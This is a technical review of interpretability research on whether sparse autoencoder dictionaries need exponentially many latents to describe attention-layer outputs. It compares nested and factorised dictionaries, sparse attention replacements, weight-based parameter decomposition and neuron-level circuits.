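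The entries also resemble the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced the second autoencoder's vectors with their nearest counterparts from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the error rose only a little.

However, the second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder vectors. The figure could have been 100 per cent if the first dictionary had consisted of exact combinations. In the twelve-head example, a dictionary for blocks of four heads has 30,000 latents, each an exact sum of four of the same 120 directions. For unrelated random directions in 768 dimensions, a rough calculation gives 10 per cent or less. The GPT-2 latents therefore have a lot in common, but nearly half of their variance remains unexplained.

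Shared directions don't prove that the latents are combinations, either. As with Till's clusters of similar latents, GPT-2 might have a separate feature for Einstein that lies close to "science" and "Germany".

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend trying several widths for each task. Their dictionaries might have been especially likely to learn combinations because their L0 was low. It rose only from 35 to 44 as the number of latents grew by a factor of 128.

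### Features that can absorb latents without limit

Extra latents can also represent the same feature many times over instead of representing combinations. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) studied feature manifolds, which are the curved sets of points that features with several dimensions can occupy, such as the circles of days and months.

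Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point exactly, but their coefficients add up to 1.27 on average. With eight evenly spaced latents, the average can fall to 1.05, because most points lie close to a latent. With 24, it is about 1.01, and it can never go below 1. The trained autoencoders "tiled" the circle in this way, and the loss stopped falling after a few dozen latents. On some higher-dimensional spheres, it kept falling until there were thousands.

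Real dictionaries may do something similar with the days of the week. In the discussion of their post, Bussmann and Leask described a single weekday latent in their dictionary of 768 latents. Their dictionary of 49,152 has separate latents for individual days.

To find out when such features would take latents away from others, Michaud and colleagues treat training as a budgeting problem. Feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents. The total loss is

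$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature when it occurs. An ordinary feature needs only one latent, so the best choice is to give one each to the $N$ most common features. If frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss that a wider dictionary could still remove falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

Now suppose that every feature is a manifold whose loss falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. At the optimum, one more latent must help equally wherever it goes, which gives

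$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, this exponent is steeper than −1, so most latents go to a handful of common features, however wide the dictionary is. The number of features with at least one latent grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary with ten times as many latents covers 5.4 times as many features.

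Even one such manifold may take up most of a dictionary's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed a single latent. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, a dictionary with 100 million latents covered just 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

They don't know whether this happens in real models, and one of their own experiments suggests that it may not. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. The encoder is a likely reason. Suppose a latent fires when its reading exceeds 0.95. At a distance of 1, it responds only to points within 18 degrees of its direction, but at a distance of 2 it responds to points within 62 degrees, which is too wide to pick out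 a narrow arc. If real features vary in strength as well as in position, they may not absorb many latents.

The model assigns each latent to one feature, so it excludes combinations by assumption. But the joint output of several heads could be treated as a single feature with many dimensions, and the latents that tile it would then represent combinations of what the heads write. Common combinations could then take up latents that would otherwise represent rare parts, as Till feared.

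### Latents that persist in wider dictionaries

The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues predicts a better outcome, in which wider dictionaries keep the common features and add rarer ones. They tested this on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, for uses such as search. The models were Google's gemini-embedding-2, whose vectors have 3,072 dimensions, and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, whose vectors have 4,096. The results are only indirect evidence about attention heads, because these text embeddings are neither head outputs nor residual-stream activations.

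Peng and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on embeddings of 90 million texts, doubling the width eight times from 512 to 131,072 and raising L0 from 32 to 128 along with it. They then looked for a one-to-one match for each direction in the 4,096-latent dictionary in each of the five wider dictionaries, counting a cosine of 0.7 or more as a match. The share of directions with a match in all five was 73 per cent for the Gemini model and 69 per cent for Nemotron.

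The same threshold could count a latent as persistent even if combinations had replaced it. If a wider dictionary replaced "red" with "red triangle" and "red square", each would have a cosine of 0.71 with "red", so "red" would count as surviving. Peng and colleagues also compared when the latents fire, which largely avoids this problem. If one red thing in ten is a triangle, and red things are a tenth of the inputs, "red" and "red triangle" have a correlation of only about 0.3. With a correlation threshold of 0.7, 60 per cent of the Gemini latents and 66 per cent of the Nemotron latents persisted, so most of the narrow dictionary's latents weren't simply replaced by more specific ones.

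They next tested whether the latents depend on the training data. They split their datasets in two ways, at random and by whether the data came from Wikipedia, and trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents on each part. In pairs of dictionaries trained on different data, between 26 and 59 per cent of the directions matched. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, gave at most 15 per cent and usually close to none, so the overlap isn't just a result of the datasets having similar overall statistics. But at least 41 per cent of the directions had no match, so the latents in a single dictionary are far from universal.

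### Broad latents that disappear and return

The most useful test for combinations looks at broad features that contain narrower ones. Peng and colleagues used first letters, geographical places and biological species because the correct hierarchy of each is known. As an example, the table shows results for the Gemini model's best latent for texts that begin with "a", giving the share of texts with each two-letter beginning on which it fired.

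| Width | L0 | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, the dictionary has no general latent for "a". Separate latents fire for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each one's direction also contains some of the general "a" direction. These mixtures are the molecules the theory predicts. At a width of 131,072, the general latent reappears, alongside separate latents for the longer beginnings.

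The broad latent broke into combinations between the narrowest dictionary and the middle one. This trend did not continue in the widest dictionary, but that dictionary also had four times the L0. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower dictionaries the same L0 as the widest, the broad latent no longer disappeared. They suggest that an overly strict limit on L0 may be the main cause of feature splitting. This agrees with the toy experiments in which a low L0 mixed features together.

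It may also explain why Leask and colleagues found so many apparent combinations, since the L0 of their dictionaries barely rose with width. But this is a guess, because the two studies differ in the kind of activation, the type of autoencoder and the method of comparison. Training dictionaries on GPT-2's residual stream while raising both width and L0 would test it.

Part of Peng and colleagues' evidence for molecules is circular. They break the directions in narrower dictionaries into directions from the widest one, so the widest dictionary's latents are pure by definition. Their comparison of cosines between latents avoids this problem. Latents for different two-letter beginnings should point in similar directions if they share a part. Among the latents for beginnings with "a", the median cosine fell from 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the dictionary of 131,072.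 This fits their account, although L0 also doubled between the two dictionaries.

### One entry per input

K-means is an older method that sorts inputs into a fixed number of clusters and describes each input by the centre of its cluster. It works like a dictionary with an L0 of 1, except that each entry has a fixed strength. If the twelve heads write at fixed strengths, k-means needs a cluster for each of the trillion combinations to describe the layer perfectly.

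Adding clusters makes the average cluster smaller, because each input belongs to exactly one. If potatoes get their own cluster, the general food cluster loses its texts about potatoes. A sparse autoencoder can add a potato latent while keeping a general food latent intact, because both can fire on the same text. Peng and colleagues' widest Gemini dictionary has increasingly specific latents for food, potatoes and hash browns.

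On the embeddings, the k-means clusters became smaller with every increase in their number, while wider autoencoders kept about as many broad latents and added more rare ones. If the wider autoencoders had mostly replaced latents for single parts with latents for combinations, broad latents would have become scarcer, because combinations occur less often. In the twelve-head layer, for instance, a latent for a pair fires only a tenth as often as a latent for one part.

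This is good evidence that wide dictionaries of embeddings don't approach one latent per combination when L0 is 32 or more. Some of the rare latents, which make up most of the widest dictionaries, could still represent combinations.

### Wider dictionaries for attention outputs

There is much less evidence on attention layers. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, including one for every attention layer of the two smaller models. The "millions" in the title is presumably a total across the many layers and sites, because each dictionary described for the smallest model has only about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

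He et al. replaced each layer's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions and measured how well the model still performed. For attention outputs at the same L0, the results varied more from layer to layer with 65,000 latents than with 16,000. In layer 2, the wider dictionaries also explained unusually little of the variance. They suggest that the extra latents split stable features into less consistent pieces, but they didn't test this.

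A wider dictionary can contain all the latents of a narrower one and leave the rest unused, so a shortage of latents can't explain why it would reconstruct worse. The poor result in layer 2 is therefore more likely a training failure than a sign that attention outputs need exponentially many latents. Still, it suggests that simply widening a dictionary may not help with attention layers.

### What an error curve says about exponential growth

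If every part in the twelve-head layer were equally common, the error of a dictionary with an L0 of 12 would fall steadily as it gained parts and reach zero at 120 latents. Real error curves bend gradually and have no such endpoint. A dictionary of parts could still produce these curves if some parts are much rarer than others, because the error would fall smoothly as the dictionary added the rarer ones.

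Combinations can produce the same curve. Suppose each of $D$ heads writes one direction with a strength that varies continuously and independently, and a method like k-means has to describe all the strengths with a single entry. Halving the typical gap between entries along every direction takes $2^D$ times as many entries and cuts the squared error to a quarter. The error therefore falls as

$$n^{-2/D}$$

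For any fixed number of heads, the error falls smoothly as a power law in dictionary width, with an exponent of −0.17 for twelve heads. But the number of entries needed to reach a given error grows exponentially with the number of heads.

The GPT-4 formula has an exponent of −0.16 at an L0 of 32. Twelve independent strengths would give almost the same exponent, and so would a long list of rare features with $\alpha = 0.16$, or curved features with $\beta = 0.16$. The match with twelve heads is a coincidence, since GPT-4's residual stream contains far more than the output of one layer. Because such different features can produce nearly the same curve, neither its smoothness nor its slope is enough to tell what the latents represent.

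Changing the number of heads would be more informative. Going from 12 heads to 24 in the k-means example halves the exponent, so cutting the error to a quarter takes 17 million times as many entries instead of 4,096 times. The closest published comparison is by Gao and colleagues, who trained autoencoders with an L0 of 32 on models of different sizes that share GPT-4's architecture. Larger models needed wider dictionaries for the same error, and their errors fell more slowly as width increased. Growing combinations would produce this pattern at a fixed L0, but larger models probably also represent more rare features, which would produce it too.

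The formula is more informative about the trade-off between width and L0. With 131,072 latents and an L0 of 128, it gives an error of 0.34. The next table shows the width it gives for the same error at a lower L0.

| L0 | Width for an error of 0.34 | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 131,000 | |
| 64 | 440,000 | 3.4 times |
| 32 | 2.4 million | 5.5 times |
| 16 | 31 million | 13 times |

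Each halving of L0 requires a larger increase in the number of latents than the one before. The same happens in the twelve-head layer, where going from an L0 of 12 to 6 takes five times as many latents, and going from 6 to 3 takes fifty times as many. The last row of the table is an extrapolation, because the widest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million latents.

This supports the part of Gibson's objection about low L0, because keeping descriptions short takes many more latents in a real model too. It doesn't show that the additional latents are combinations. Gao and colleagues warn that errors at different widths can't be compared fairly, since the active latents in a wider dictionary can carry more information. Identifying one latent takes 17 bits in a dictionary of 131,072 and 24 bits in one of 16 million, so 32 active latents can carry 224 more bits. A wider dictionary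 can use those bits to reduce the error whether or not its latents correspond to anything in the network.

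## Decompositions that build in separate parts

An ordinary sparse autoencoder can use extra latents for combinations because its training objective doesn't distinguish combinations from their parts. Researchers have tried to change this by constraining the dictionary, giving its latents a different form, and decomposing the network's weights instead of its activations.

### Nested dictionaries

In a Matryoshka autoencoder, the first latents in the dictionary must work without the rest. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) trains these autoencoders in three steps.

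1. The encoder computes all the coefficients and applies BatchTopK, as in an ordinary autoencoder.
2. The decoder reconstructs the activation several times, first from a small group of latents, then from a larger group that contains the first, and finally from the whole dictionary.
3. Training minimises the sum of the errors,

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert a - \hat a_m \rVert_2^2$$

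where $\hat a_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. (There is also an auxiliary term.) Their main dictionaries have 65,536 latents, with smaller dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 nested inside.

BatchTopK limits the number of parts per input, and nothing penalises the total. The small dictionaries restore some of the pressure towards parts that widening removes. In the layer of twelve heads with ten directions each, suppose only the largest of five nested dictionaries has room for the 600 pairs. Covering one more head lowers the squared error by 1 in every reconstruction that includes the latent. An active latent for a part covers one head, and placing it in the smallest dictionary includes it in all five reconstructions, so it lowers the total loss by 5. An active latent for a pair covers two heads but is included in only one reconstruction, so it lowers the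 total loss by 2. In an ordinary autoencoder the figures are 1 and 2, so a latent for a pair reduces the loss more when L0 is tight.

But this works only if the smaller dictionaries are too small for the combinations. If the smallest dictionary has 2,048 entries, all 600 pairs fit in it, and each active pair would lower its loss by 10. Nobody knows how many parts a real layer has, so choosing the nested sizes involves some guesswork.

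Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka autoencoder explained 70 per cent of the variance, compared with 72 per cent for BatchTopK, and the five reconstructions increased training time by about 50 per cent. On a test with words' first letters, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, and it needed one latent per letter instead of three. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the small dictionaries less weight in the loss, the model's predictions suffered less but absorption increased, so the same constraint seems to both reduce absorption and worsen the predictions.

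They also looked for composed latents by training a second autoencoder on the decoder vectors, as Leask and colleagues did with GPT-2. It explained 55 per cent of the variance for BatchTopK and 42 per cent for Matryoshka. The figure rose with width for BatchTopK but stayed roughly constant for Matryoshka.

This is weaker evidence about combinations than it seems. A latent for "comma" that has absorbed "punctuation" also shares a direction with other latents, so the drop from 55 to 42 could come from less absorption without any reduction in latents like "red triangle". Their toy experiment has the same limitation, because its 20 features form a tree, where a child occurs only with its parent, and it includes no independent features such as colours and shapes. On models trained to play board games, where the correct features are known, Matryoshka autoencoders had no clear advantage over other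 types. There is good evidence that nesting helps with hierarchies, but little that it helps with independent heads.

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) write that Matryoshka latents can also remain redundant or composite. They tried to extract a more reliable set by repeatedly training an autoencoder and keeping the latents with the largest estimated effect on next-token loss. Each new run kept only those latents' encoder directions and relearned everything else. After seven rounds with a dictionary of about 65,000 latents, 197 had survived the last two selections. Selecting by effect on the loss favors latents that the network uses, but a latent can have a large effect and still represent a combination of features.

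Nesting addresses the objection only to the extent that the objection is about training. It doesn't change what a dictionary can represent, and the dictionary still needs latents for conjunctions.

### Dictionaries built from products

Factorised dictionaries build a large set of latents from smaller lists. KronSAE, a design from 2025, arranges its latents in many small grids. The encoder computes one number $p_i$ for each row of a grid and one number $q_j$ for each column, and combines them into

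$$z_{ij} = \sqrt{p_i\,q_j}$$

if both are positive, and zero otherwise. The latent in row $i$ and column $j$ is thus a soft version of "$i$ and $j$". A TopK rule then keeps the largest coefficients.

If the twelve heads are paired up, six grids of ten by ten produce 600 coefficients from 120 encoder directions. This saves computation because an encoder has to compute every coefficient before the inactive ones can be dropped, while a decoder can skip them. But KronSAE's decoder has a separate vector for every cell of every grid. KronSAE takes less computation to detect combinations but still needs a latent for each one, so by itself it doesn't answer the objection.

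A decoder could be factorised too, and the result depends on the rule. Suppose each cell's vector must be a sum, $d_{ij} = a_i + b_j$. Then

$$\sum_{ij} z_{ij}\,d_{ij} = \sum_i \Big(\sum_j z_{ij}\Big) a_i + \sum_j \Big(\sum_i z_{ij}\Big) b_j$$

which is a dictionary of parts again, with 20 vectors per grid instead of 100. It is a slightly worse one, because the total strength on the $a$ side always equals the total on the $b$ side. It can't represent one head writing at strength 3 while the other writes at strength 1.

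If each cell's vector is a coordinate-by-coordinate product, $d_{ij} = a_i * b_j$, the dictionary matches the binding code from hyperdimensional computing, in which 120 vectors determine all trillion products. Factorising would answer the objection about conjunctions only in this case. But the researcher has to guess the network's rule for combining vectors, and a dictionary of products would fit a plain sum of the heads' outputs badly.

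### Many small attention heads

Lorsa, or low-rank sparse attention, which He and colleagues proposed in 2025, turns the dictionary entries into attention heads. It replaces a layer's few large heads with a much larger number of small ones. Each small head has an attention pattern, reads a single direction $v_s$ from earlier positions and writes a single direction $w_s$:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_{s \in S_i} \Big(\sum_{j \le i} A^{s}_{ij}\,\langle v_s, x_j\rangle\Big)\, w_s$$

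At each position, only the $k$ heads with the strongest outputs are kept, and these form the set $S_i$. Training minimises the difference between the sum of their outputs and the original layer's output. As with TopK autoencoders, the objective limits the number of parts per input, and the researcher sets the total number of parts in advance.

For the layer in the example, 120 small heads with 12 active at a time would be enough, as in a dictionary of parts. If $k$ is below 12, Lorsa also has to leave out or merge some parts.

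However, merging parts is harder for small heads than for an autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder can respond to a pair and stay off when only one part is present. A small head's coefficient is an average of readings from earlier tokens, so if one part comes from "Mary" and the other from "store", their contributions add, and the head responds partially to either alone. This makes composed entries less likely but doesn't rule them out, because selecting the strongest $k$ heads can remove some of these partial responses.

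Lorsa also keeps some information that dictionaries trained on head outputs discard. A latent for "Mary, copied from earlier" doesn't show where the copy came from, but a small head includes the attention pattern used to copy it. Copying is still split across many small heads, because each can write only one direction. But groups of small heads share their query and key weights, so a researcher may be able to recognise a common rule from the shared pattern. The drawbacks are that the replacement layer has many more attention patterns to compute, and whatever error remains in its output.

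### Splitting the weights

A replacement layer can produce the right outputs through computations that the original never performs. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) raise this concern about dictionary methods in general, because a much wider replacement can represent functions that the original layer can't. They instead split the network's own weights into parts.

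The line of work began with attribution-based parameter decomposition, the 2025 method that Gibson named among those that minimise only the parts used per input. It writes the full list of weights $\theta$ as a sum of components $P_c$, each as large as the network itself. For every input, it estimates how much each component affects the output and keeps only the most important ones, $S(x)$. Its loss has the form

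$$\Big\lVert \theta - \sum_c P_c \Big\rVert_2^2 + \beta\, D\Big(f(x \mid \theta),\; f\big(x \mid \textstyle\sum_{c \in S(x)} P_c\big)\Big) + \alpha \sum_{c \in S(x)} R(P_c)$$

The first term makes the components add up to the original weights. The second measures how much the output changes when only the selected components remain. In the third, $R$ is a smooth substitute for the rank of a component's matrices. The complexity sums include only the components used on a given input, so Gibson's description is accurate.

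Storing many copies of a network takes a lot of memory, so the next version, stochastic parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$. Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. A separate small network estimates each piece's causal importance $g_c$ on the current input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). Training then scales each piece by a random number between $g_c$ and 1 and requires the output to stay the same.

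Bushnaq and colleagues add masks chosen by an adversary, which searches within the same limits for the scaling that does the most damage. Their full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 \sum_c \lvert g_c\rvert^p + \beta_4 \sum_c \lvert g_c\rvert^p \log_2(1 + n_c) + \beta_5 \lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2$$

averaged over token positions. Here $n_c$ adds up $\lvert g_c \rvert^p$ over the whole batch, so it measures how often a piece is needed, and $\Delta$ is the part of the weights that the pieces don't account for.

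| Method | Parts per input | Total number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based (2025) | Limited, with a penalty on the complexity of those in use | No penalty |
| Stochastic (2025) | Penalty on the sum of importances | No penalty |
| Adversarial (2026) | The same penalty, plus one on frequently needed parts | No penalty |

The frequency penalty pushes the total number of pieces up, because it favours many rare pieces over a few common ones. A piece that is needed at $n$ positions adds $n \log_2(1+n)$ to the penalty before averaging. If eight pieces each handle an eighth of those positions, together they add $n \log_2(1 + n/8)$, which is about $3n$ less.

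Bushnaq and colleagues motivate this with a toy network from Gibson (2025). The network runs 64 small circuits through layers of 21 neurons, with only one circuit active at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that share an input or output neuron, so the matrices in each group sum to a rank-one matrix. A decomposition into eight merged pieces and one into 64 separate pieces both use one piece per input, so the importance penalty is the same for both.

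This is the reverse of the exponential problem, because the decomposition may have too few components, each performing several functions. It also complicates Gibson's inequality, because minimising the total number of components would select the eight merged ones, although the network has 64 circuits.

### Why pairs fail the ablation test

The requirement that unneeded components can be switched on in any combination rules out composed parts. Suppose a decomposition of the twelve-head layer had a component for every pair of outputs from two heads. The weights that make the first head write $a_1$ would appear in ten components, one for each output of the second head. When the heads write $a_1$ and $b_1$, only the component for that pair would count as necessary. But the adversary could switch on the other nine components that write $a_1$, and each would add another copy of it, so the first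 head's output could reach ten times its proper strength.

Separate parts pass this test because turning the weights for $a_2$ on or off has little effect on an input that doesn't need $a_2$. A rank-one piece also usually can't contain two unrelated parts, because their sum has rank two.

Bushnaq and colleagues use the same argument to explain why their method shouldn't split one mechanism into many narrow versions. They tested this by varying the number of available pieces by a factor of eight. The number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, with similar sparsity and error, even though nothing in the objective counts the pieces. They also trained transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that imitate an MLP's computation, and found that the number of latents in use rose almost in proportion to the dictionary's size.

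The decompositions pass the test only against a weak adversary. After a 20-step search for harmful masks, the output diverged from the original model's by 0.83. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25, compared with 67 when every weight matrix was set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, but with a gap this large, some pieces may not be properly separate. They also saw signs that some pieces take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the reading along $v_c$ is positive or negative.

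### What the weights of an attention layer contain

The decomposed model is small, with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads each. Decomposing its 24 matrices left 9,972 pieces in use, and each position needed an average of 205 of them. Using the importances as masks raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.99, which the original model had reached after 9 per cent of its training. That percentage is close to the figure for GPT-4 with Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder, even though the new method replaces the whole network instead of one layer's activations. However, comparing such different models on this measure is risky.

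The comparison with transcoders is more direct. On the MLP layers, the weight decomposition gave a lower loss at the same sparsity when each method used its usual objective. This advantage disappeared when the two methods' objectives matched, although the transcoders did worse than the weight decomposition on an objective they hadn't been trained on.

In the attention layers, the pieces usually span several heads. The second layer has 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in use. Leaving out the effect of position, they determine head $h$'s attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ as

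$$\sum_{c,\,c'} \langle v_c, x_i\rangle \; \langle u^h_c, u^h_{c'}\rangle \; \langle v_{c'}, x_j\rangle$$

where $c$ runs over query pieces and $c'$ over key pieces. Each of the 720 pairs can have its own effect on the score, but the description needs only 63 pieces, because the network's own multiplication combines them.

One query piece is needed on 97 per cent of tokens. It directs attention to the most recent tokens when combined with a key piece that is needed almost everywhere, and to earlier boundaries in the text when combined with a key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. In a third, more selective interaction, a query piece for verbs like "is" and "seems" combines with a key piece for "it", so that the score is high when both are present. This conjunction does not require a separate entry for "it is".

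Bushnaq and colleagues tested the first of these by removing query pieces one at a time. Removing the common piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had paid them much attention, while removing others made almost no difference. This is better evidence than the pieces' non-zero weights in several heads, which Bushnaq and colleagues consider weak evidence.

The heads involved mostly write to different subspaces, so they seem to share a rule for where to attend but carry different information. The weight decomposition has entries for the attention rule itself, which an activation dictionary lacks, and describes that information with separate value and output pieces. The resulting parts are close to the manageable set that Gibson wanted.

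Parameter decomposition addresses the objection in all three senses. The pieces add up to the weights, the ablation test discourages combinations, and the network's own nonlinear steps compute conjunctions from the pieces. But it noticeably reduced accuracy in a very small model. The detailed findings come mostly from a single attention layer, and the experiments didn't vary the number of heads.

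### Short explanations of single inputs

Gibson also warned that a short explanation of one input may be unfaithful, and the same decomposition provides an example. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.59 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that preserves this prediction when everything else is switched off. They found six pieces, which encode that a princess is female and that "lost" is a verb likely to precede a pronoun. With only these six active, the probability rose to 0.90.

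The six pieces are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out most of what the model uses to suppress other answers. When an adversary could partly switch the other pieces back on, the probability of the answer fell below 0.0005. A set chosen to withstand this interference had 150 pieces, and even then the probability dropped to 0.44. Minimising parts per input without the stricter test gave an explanation 25 times too short.

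A more radical alternative is to use no dictionary at all. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". They scored each MLP neuron by its estimated effect on the choice between the singular and plural verb, kept the highest-scoring neurons and set the rest to their average values. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each position, were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference. Circuits made of latents from autoencoders on the MLP outputs were no smaller.

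Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because they used the wrong coordinates as neurons. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, then mixes the resulting activations into the vector it adds to the residual stream. Researchers had usually treated the coordinates of that vector as the "neurons". Using the activations from before the mixing step made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating effects closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

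Neurons avoid the problem of composed latents because there is no sparsity penalty and the architecture fixes their number. They also require no dictionary training, introduce no reconstruction error, and need only one backward pass through the model for scoring. However, the finding covers only MLP neurons. An attention head's output doesn't pass through a comparable nonlinear function that would single out its coordinates, so researchers still need another way to divide it.

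The figure of 200 may also be too low, for the same reason as the six pieces. Setting the other neurons to their averages is only one way to remove them, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect that circuits found with such tests often leave out parts that matter. When Arora and colleagues instead set only the circuit's neurons to their averages, nearly all of the preference disappeared. This makes a large independent route to the answer unlikely, but it doesn't show whether neurons outside the circuit can interfere with the circuit.

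Even a circuit this sparse is hard to interpret. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method returned 257 neurons, and the researchers manually picked out 23 with clear meanings.
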